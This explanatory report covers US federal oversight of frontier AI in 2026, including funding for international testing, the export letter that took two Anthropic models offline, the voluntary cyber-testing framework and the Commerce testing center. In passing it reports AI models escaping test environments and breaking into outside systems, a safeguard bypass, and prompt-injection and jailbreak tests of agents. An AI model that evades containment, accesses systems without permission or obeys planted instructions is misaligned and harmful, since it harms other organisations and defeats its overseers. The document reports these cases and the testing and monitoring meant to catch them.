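# The US federal role in AI oversight, and whether Washington should fund international technical coordination on AI development

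## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

The United States government oversees the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly by agreement with the companies that build them. Federal testers examine some models before release, with the companies' permission. CAISSI, a small center in the Commerce Department, does part of this testing. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) earlier in 2026. Older general laws, such as those on consumer protection, apply to AI companies as they do to other firms. Whether the government should also pay for technical work on AI with other countries is a separate question.

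The question is whether Congress and the federal agencies should spend public money so that American scientists and engineers can work with foreign counterparts to test AI systems, study how to make them safer, exchange warnings about accidents or build inspection tools. If so, which of these should they pay for, and with which countries? This could mean sending a few government scientists to London to run tests with British colleagues, or paying engineers for several years to build a measuring device that Chinese and American inspectors would trust equally. A person can consistently favor the first and oppose the second.

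Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. It is awkward to define in law because the threshold changes as models improve. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued by President Biden and no longer in force, made one federal attempt with the term "dual-use foundation model", where dual-use means useful for both harmless and harmful ends. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and work across many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.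 The definition covered models even if they had safeguards against such uses.

### Four kinds of joint work

International technical coordination is scientific and engineering work that several countries do jointly to test AI, make it safer, report incidents or check compliance with agreements about it. The term does not cover diplomacy alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms differently, using "coordination" when parties pursue a shared goal separately and "collaboration" when they work together. Its example of coordination is a statement that ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed in Seoul. The funding question is mostly about what the paper calls collaboration, because a joint statement costs little, while a joint experiment needs staff, computers and secure rooms.

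The first kind is joint testing, along with the measurement standards it requires. Two teams can get different scores from the same model if one gives it better tools or more attempts, so they have to agree on a method before they can compare results. The American and British AI safety institutes have run a joint testing exercise.

The second is shared safety research, much of which happens without any government program. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and has stayed ahead since. Most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The count excludes incomplete data from 2023 and 2024, and it doesn't measure who paid for the work or how much it mattered.

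The third kind, an incident reporting channel, is an agreed way for one government to tell another about a serious AI failure or attack. Suppose an American cloud company finds an AI agent running outside its owner's control and spreading to servers in Japan. With a channel, American officials would know whom to call in Tokyo at any hour and which technical details to send. Funding would cover the staff, the secure lines and the work of agreeing on what counts as an incident.

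The fourth kind consists of verification tools, the technical and inspection methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. For example, a meter on a data center's chips might show inspectors how much compute (computing power) a training run used, without exposing the model. Bucknall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked on methods for checking nuclear agreements.

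For each of these, working with allies and working with China are separate choices, which makes eight decisions with different risks. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draws on secrets that the United States might share with Britain but would be very unlikely to share with China. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so a joint project can make a rival's models more capable as well as safer. There is more reason to include China in work on verification, because a tool that only allies trust is of little use for checking an agreement with China. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be best suited to cooperation between rivals. They compare risks but do not try to measure how much each area would gain from cooperation.

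Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, which would not be true of every AI project.

### How federal money reaches the work

The process starts with the President's budget request, which is only a proposal. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed about $1 billion in core funding for international organizations, down from $4 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute. Congress did not follow the request and provided $2.6 billion for international dues and peacekeeping, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The two figures cover somewhat different accounts, so the gap between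 them is approximate.

Congress normally acts twice, first to authorize an activity and then to fund it. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, defines an authorization as a law that sets out what the government may do, for example by creating a program. An authorization supplies no money. An appropriation lets an agency commit funds and make payments from the Treasury for stated purposes, usually within a set period. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation. The practice of authorizing first comes from House and Senate rules, and Congress can set it aside.

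An agency can generally run a program that Congress has funded but never authorized, but it cannot run one that Congress has authorized but not funded, and it generally may not use money from its other accounts to do so. For example, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISSI, which was still called CAISI in June 2026. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, and passing the bill would not by itself provide the $20 million.

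Statutes require specific authorization before Congress funds the State and Energy departments, both of which have an interest in work abroad. Saturno treats these requirements as instructions from Congress to itself, which a later appropriation can override. Congress routinely waives the requirement for most foreign affairs money, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations* (2026) notes.

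Regular appropriations come in twelve annual bills, and a joint AI project could easily need money from more than one. The foreign affairs bill funds diplomats and international dues. Another funds the Commerce Department, including its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of basic research at universities. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for that second bill. The sums at issue for AI testing are a very small part of that total.

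Once an agency has money, it can spend it in several ways:

- It can make a grant, usually to a university or nonprofit group that proposes its own research.
- It can sign a contract for something specific, such as testing software.
- It can pay for staff time at the national laboratories, the government research sites where many of its weapons and energy scientists work.
- It can contribute to an international body.

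Contributions are either dues that a treaty or law obliges the United States to pay or voluntary payments. The Congressional Research Service lists the two under separate headings of the foreign affairs bill. A new AI body without a treaty would probably depend on voluntary payments, which are more vulnerable to cuts. The Center for Global Development found that, for fiscal 2026, the administration requested no money for an account that had supported about $500 million in voluntary payments two years earlier.

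### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually addressed to federal officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) traces its legal force to the President's constitutional powers and to powers that Congress has delegated. Within those limits, an order can reassign staff, set deadlines for plans, create a council of agencies or steer existing grant funds toward a new purpose, all without new money.

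An executive order cannot create funds. Under House precedent, it does not by itself even count as authorization for an appropriation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up voluntary pre-release review of frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of their new duties under the order, because it relies on money they already have.

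Orders also differ in whether they bind companies. A binding rule rests on legal authority, and a company that breaks it can face legal consequences. Under a voluntary framework, the government states what it wants, and companies may join, decline or leave. A voluntary framework is quicker to arrange, but it does not cover major developers that stay out. President Biden's 2023 order included a binding reporting requirement, while the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains a clause against reading its framework as authority for mandatory licensing. Funding does not require binding rules. Congress could pay for joint testing with Britain or Japan and still leave every American company free to refuse to take part.

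### From the 2023 commitments to January 2025

At the White House on July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes no penalty for breaking these commitments. It lists twenty governments that the administration had consulted, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the United Kingdom but not China.

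Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. The White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action", which followed on October 30, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

The order's firmest provision used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the President powers over industry for national defense. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until officials wrote a better definition, this duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach the 10^26 threshold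 in just under twelve days.

Much of the order concerned other countries. Biden told the State Department to lead work on an international framework for managing AI risks, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to plan its engagement on global technical standards. The principles in the Federal Register text include promoting AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors", but the section assigning the international work refers repeatedly to "allies and partners". The order provided no new money for this work and applied only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

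President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. A follow-up order that month made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump also directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy.

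The 2023 reporting duty ended with the order that created it, and Executive Order 14409 now provides the framework for pre-release review. This history matters for funding because Biden's international program rested on a presidential order and lasted less than fifteen months. A later president cannot repeal a statute by order, though Congress can still cut off a program that a statute created.

Some people want Washington to fund technical work that includes China because they think the two leading AI powers share risks that neither can manage alone. Some would fund joint work only with allies, and others would not fund any international technical work.

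## How the federal government oversees frontier AI now

Federal oversight of frontier AI rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and on a few older laws that, unlike the order's voluntary process, are binding. That process covers one danger, the use of AI in cyberattacks. A good part of the order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defense of the government's own computers. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration used one of the older laws, an export law, in a way that took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide.

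### What the order sets up

Section 3 gave three departments until August 1 to build a secret test of AI models and an accompanying voluntary review process. The departments were the Treasury; the Defense Department (which the administration also calls the Department of War), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. CISA helps civilian agencies and private operators defend their systems. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through NIST.

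The test is a classified benchmark that scores how well a model carries out advanced cyber operations. A typical task might be to find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write code that exploits it. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't state the threshold and the benchmark is classified, so the public can't tell which models qualify. Developers may not know in advance either, because the order requires agencies to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

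The NSA director has the final say, though the order is a little unclear about what that covers. The three departments must "determine the threshold", but the director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, this covers only where the threshold is set. The law firm Ropes & Gray and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both take it to cover the decision on each model as well. They are probably right, since the order names nobody else to make that decision.

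Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere in the order, Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get this kind of help.

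The order allows a maximum of 30 days for access, and that period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Some press accounts made this sound stricter than it is. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), for example, described access at least 30 days before public release.

A separate provision gave the Treasury until July 2 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. When several teams scan the same software with AI tools, they can waste effort on the same flaws or publish details before a patch exists. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Joining is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had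 not specifically requested money for it in the fiscal 2027 budget.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only how officials may read Section 3, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under statutes. If Congress had earlier given a department a licensing power broad enough to cover AI models, the order would not stop the department from using it.

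### An imagined model, from first contact to release

Suppose a company called Larkspur finishes training a model early in 2027. It plans to release the model to trusted partners on April 15 and to the public on May 20. The steps below follow the order's text because the White House has not made the final framework public. The framework's details may differ.

1. On March 1, Larkspur asks the government whether its model is likely to be covered. The order names no single office to call, since the Treasury, the NSA and CISA designed the process together. There is no deadline for asking, and Larkspur may decline to ask at all.
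2. The NSA runs the model through the classified benchmark, and its director decides whether the score passes the threshold. The order sets no deadline for an answer. Larkspur may decline to hand over the model. If the score falls below the threshold, the process ends here.
3. The director designates the model. On March 16, 30 days before the partner release, Larkspur opens it to government testers under an agreement on confidentiality and intellectual property. The order doesn't specify which agency's staff do this testing. Larkspur may offer ten days instead of 30, or refuse.
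4. In the same weeks, Larkspur and federal officials pick the trusted partners: a hospital chain, two regional banks and a power company. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and no deadline. Larkspur may decline the government's help and pick its own early users.
5. The partners get the model on April 15. One of the banks finds a flaw in a widely used payment program and reports it to the clearinghouse, where officials led by the Treasury confirm it and arrange a patch. Neither Larkspur nor the bank has to take part, and no deadline applies to the repair.
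6. Larkspur releases the model to the public on May 20. It needs no permit from any agency.

The third step becomes difficult if, on the last day of access, the testers find that the model can disable a common type of power-grid controller. They can ask Larkspur to wait, but the order contains no procedure for objecting and no power to delay the release. If Larkspur refuses, officials would have to find that power in another law.

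### How an export letter took two models offline

They did so in June 2026, before the framework existed. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had switched off both models for all users worldwide.

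The letter's legal basis was export control law. Normally the department publishes a list of controlled goods and technologies, and a company needs a license to send a listed item to certain destinations. An "is informed" letter bypasses the list and immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, without public comment. The department keeps such letters private and has sent them fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

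This letter required a license for any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. Americans could still use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

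Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

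It is doubtful that these grounds support such a broad order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things officials might have been controlling. The model's weights fall most clearly under the law, since they are plainly technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model remotely, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees. Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, arguably fall under the law too, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items.

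Remote access to the running model fits the export rules worst. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying code or technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring some remote use under the law, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also an odd basis for cutting off users worldwide. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing in part that the directive went beyond what the statute allows.

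The two sides also disputed the facts. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed a handful of software flaws that much weaker models could also find. In one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

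Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but its account is easier to check than the government's because the company named the models it tested. The administration never published the letter or its evidence. If weaker models could do the same things, cutting off Fable alone worldwide removed little danger. The government still had reason to want the technique blocked, and Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

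The department relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. This let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In a June 30 letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the department wrote that "a license is no longer required" for either model. Users regained access to Fable on July 1.

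Many observers wondered whether the administration was singling out Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export letter. But OpenAI faced pressure too. On June 26 it launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. That arrangement, made five weeks before the framework was due, closely resembles the one in the order.

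OpenAI and Anthropic were both pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI objected to this kind of government access becoming "the long-term default". Anthropic wanted a process set by statute, with clear rules based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that month that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic, which had received the letter, therefore accepted that a power to stop releases should exist but objected to how officials had used their existing one.

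Anthropic then promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, to join the Treasury's clearinghouse, and to provide staff and computing power for joint work. The commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic made them just after two weeks in which it could not sell its best product. Congressional Research Service analysts suggested that Congress consider how the suspension would affect companies' compliance with the order. The suspension may well increase compliance, since a company that refuses a request now has to consider the risk of receiving a letter.

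The episode also matters for joint work with other countries. Anthropic's wider group of cyber-defense partners includes foreign organizations, and on June 30 it was still negotiating with the federal government over their access. British government scientists would have needed a license to test Mythos during those weeks, despite the two governments' close ties.

### The classified framework and the company accord

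Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the government's own use of AI. It directs the defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also directs the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centers, which could include joint testing and research. The memorandum therefore gives agencies a reason to do technical safety work with companies, but no new power over model releases.

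The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework had met the August 1 deadline but that officials would not disclose who had seen it. Officials also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

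The next day, officials discussed the framework privately with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House had not released the document by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

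There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret. Publishing it would show attackers which abilities the government fears most and let developers train their models to score just under the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, which sets rules on who tests a model, how long testing takes and how a company can dispute a result. Publishing those rules would reveal nothing about cyber weapons, and outsiders need them to judge whether the process works.

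Over the summer, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a similar incident.

The administration responded with an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. The name reflects Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

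*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up. The first is a set of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts to enter outside systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three.

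If a test model at one of these companies broke into another firm's servers, the first layer should detect the break-in and the second should establish why the barrier failed. The auditor would later check that the company had actually fixed the barrier, and the board committee would hear about all of it. A government agency might not hear about the incident, because none of the four layers reports to the government.

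The accord is broader than Executive Order 14409, since it covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. It also goes further into company management than the 2023 White House commitments did, by calling for outside auditors and board committees. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories. The text is about a page long and creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump described it as "morally binding", but a company that dropped its auditor would face no penalty under it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and left open the possibility of future laws.

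Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's value depends mostly on how much access the auditors get, whether they can publish what they find, and whether companies pick lenient ones. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States was sticking with self-regulation.

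On October 4 Trump announced a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes its task as coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World", while protecting Americans' interests. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) lists its four leaders:

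- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the group
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

They report to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The force also handles the government's contacts with AI companies, consumer and religious groups, and operators of critical infrastructure. Its membership suggests an emphasis on security and government hiring. It has no members from the State Department, which conducts diplomacy, or the Commerce Department, which does the civilian testing and wrote the June export letter, although an international technical program would need both departments.

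### Consumer protection and criminal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company for unfair or deceptive practices. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, and unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena doesn't mean that the commission has found a violation. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the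 design of its models.

This power could give the accord some legal force. If a company falsely tells the public that independent auditors check its models, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. It has long brought such cases over broken privacy promises, including a large one against Facebook in 2019. But the FTC mostly acts after something has gone wrong, and its legal standards concern consumers. A model could help a foreign army break into a power grid without misleading or harming any customer of the company that built it. Ferguson's two roles are also in tension, since the FTC is investigating two companies while its chairman helps lead the body that manages the government's relations with them.

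Criminal law applies to people who use AI to commit crimes. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". The order names three existing statutes for these cases, on identification fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. It creates no new crime, because a president can't do that by order.

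These laws are harder to apply to a developer whose own model breaks into a stranger's system during a test. The main hacking statute generally requires intentional access without authorization, and in such a case no person may have intended the break-in. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies that deploy AI agents to check whether prosecutors could treat an agent's behavior as exceeding its authorized access, and adds that a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, narrowed the statute. Prosecutors can use criminal law to deter attackers but not, in practice, to supervise testing inside a laboratory.

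### Who checks the checker, and why the process is voluntary

The main criticism of the order concerns the NSA's double role. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the agency both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. If the benchmark relies on an outdated type of attack, a dangerous model could pass as harmless, and no university researcher could notice because the test is classified.

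The organization proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centers are private or university-run institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience in cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a company left out could see why.

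This would largely remove the conflict of interest with AI companies, but not the one with the Defense Department, which sponsors the proposed centers and includes the NSA. The centers may hesitate to tell their main customer that its test is poor. Their review would still be better than no second opinion, and it could start quickly because the contracts already exist, but it would add time to a process that the order limits to 30 days.

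Critics also object that the order covers only cyber risk. A model that gave expert help with building a biological weapon, or that deceived its operators, would not be a covered frontier model if it was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, which under President Biden's 2023 order included keeping models in line with human values, toward protection against threats such as cyberattacks. It adds that the process could miss risks if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The accord partly fills the gap on biological and chemical risks, but the companies do the checking for those risks.

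The administration's main reason for a voluntary approach is speed. In the order's opening section, Trump credits rapid growth in AI to the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" and refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Clayton made a security argument after the September meeting, saying the consensus there was that American leadership in AI matters most for national security. On that view, a rule that slows American companies more than Chinese ones makes the country less safe, even if the rule works as intended.

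A voluntary process also has practical advantages. Officials built this one in 60 days, while a statute could take years, and they can change the benchmark whenever models improve. The largest developers have cooperated to some degree, but it is hard to know how much the voluntary design contributed, because their most visible cooperation came during or just after the export controls on Anthropic. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks with broad participation to become standards that companies feel obliged to meet.

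The June suspension is the strongest evidence against the present mix. The administration avoided a licensing law to spare companies regulation, then imposed a license requirement by private letter, on disputed facts and with uncertain legal authority. Companies lost the freedom of a voluntary system without gaining the predictability of a legal one. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set the standards and the procedure. Bills for mandatory review have yet to become law, and a statute could still be slow or badly drafted, but companies would at least know beforehand which test they have to pass and where they can appeal.

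Putting an intelligence agency in charge makes international work harder. Ropes & Gray points out that foreign developers, or their governments, may balk at sending models to an American spy agency for secret evaluation, and that this could drive American and foreign AI industries apart. Close intelligence partners such as Britain could probably get access to a classified benchmark under existing arrangements, but most countries could not. Testers in Brazil or India, for example, would have no way to compare their results with the NSA's. Joint testing with most of the world needs a civilian agency that can share its methods with foreigners.

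## The Commerce Department's testing center and the bills in Congress

CAISSI is the federal government's main civilian tester of frontier AI, and no statute requires it to exist. Commerce secretaries under two presidents set it up and reshaped it, and a later one could close it. Several members of Congress want to write the center into law or create a stronger regulator, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

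### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, days after the President signed his executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside NIST, the federal measurement agency. The institute's staff were to work out how to test models for dangerous abilities and check whether their safeguards work. They could not compel any company to cooperate. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give them access to major new models before and after release.

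In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the department's AI testing center the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* credits Lutnick with creating the center, but Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) more accurately calls the change a rebranding. Lutnick also narrowed the center's mission, telling it to concentrate on national security risks, such as AI that helps with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses. Its international role was to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. This gave foreign governments deciding whether to share test results with the center some reason to see it as partly an advocate for American industry.

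The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, came into use in the fall of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The order seems to have affected the center's name more than its work. The staff's reporting line also changed that fall, which was the larger change.

### What the center tests, and how

Most of the center's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Its work on Anthropic's Fable 5 safeguards in June was typical because the company needed an outside opinion and the center had staff who could give one. The center can examine open-weight models without permission, since anyone can download them.

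It did so in September 2025, when it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One test concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The testers planted hostile instructions in material the agents had to read, to see whether the agents would abandon their tasks and obey. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents running on leading American models. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

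Those are large gaps, and they concern security flaws that would matter to any government or company using the models. But Lutnick had told the agency that reported these results to promote American AI, so it was important that outsiders could read its method as well as the scores.

The center also develops tests with private companies. Scale AI, which builds AI evaluation systems, signed a research and development agreement with the center in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem that Scale released on October 28. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Earlier benchmarks mostly used plainly harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. DualChem uses realistic questions with an ambiguous purpose, where the same procedure could yield a useful material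 or a dangerous one.

The set has 600 questions, on topics including molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected them, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also found that the models' ratings of how dangerous each question was often differed significantly from experts' ratings. Even when a model recognized that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered.

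Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, found that last result the most surprising. A well-designed safeguard should make a model refuse more often as the danger rises and the benefit falls, but the models showed no such pattern. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because a correct written answer doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the procedure in a laboratory. The benchmark therefore measures one part of the help a model might give. Scale also has a commercial interest in the approach. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" for other subjects.

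DualChem's questions are secret because developers can train models on public tests and inflate the scores. NIST seems to have had the same concern when it opened its AI Technology Evaluation platform in July 2026. The platform grades models in selected areas on data that *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) calls exclusive. As with the NSA's classified benchmark, secrecy makes joint testing harder, and each additional institution that holds the questions makes a leak more likely. Two governments can manage that risk with a confidentiality agreement, but ten would find it harder.

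### The center in late 2026

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News on November 8, found the center struggling. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the department hired a director and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director since then.

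The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August. On August 4, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its standards for judging a model's risk to national security, which *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) calls opaque. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one company it tests did not consider it a burden.

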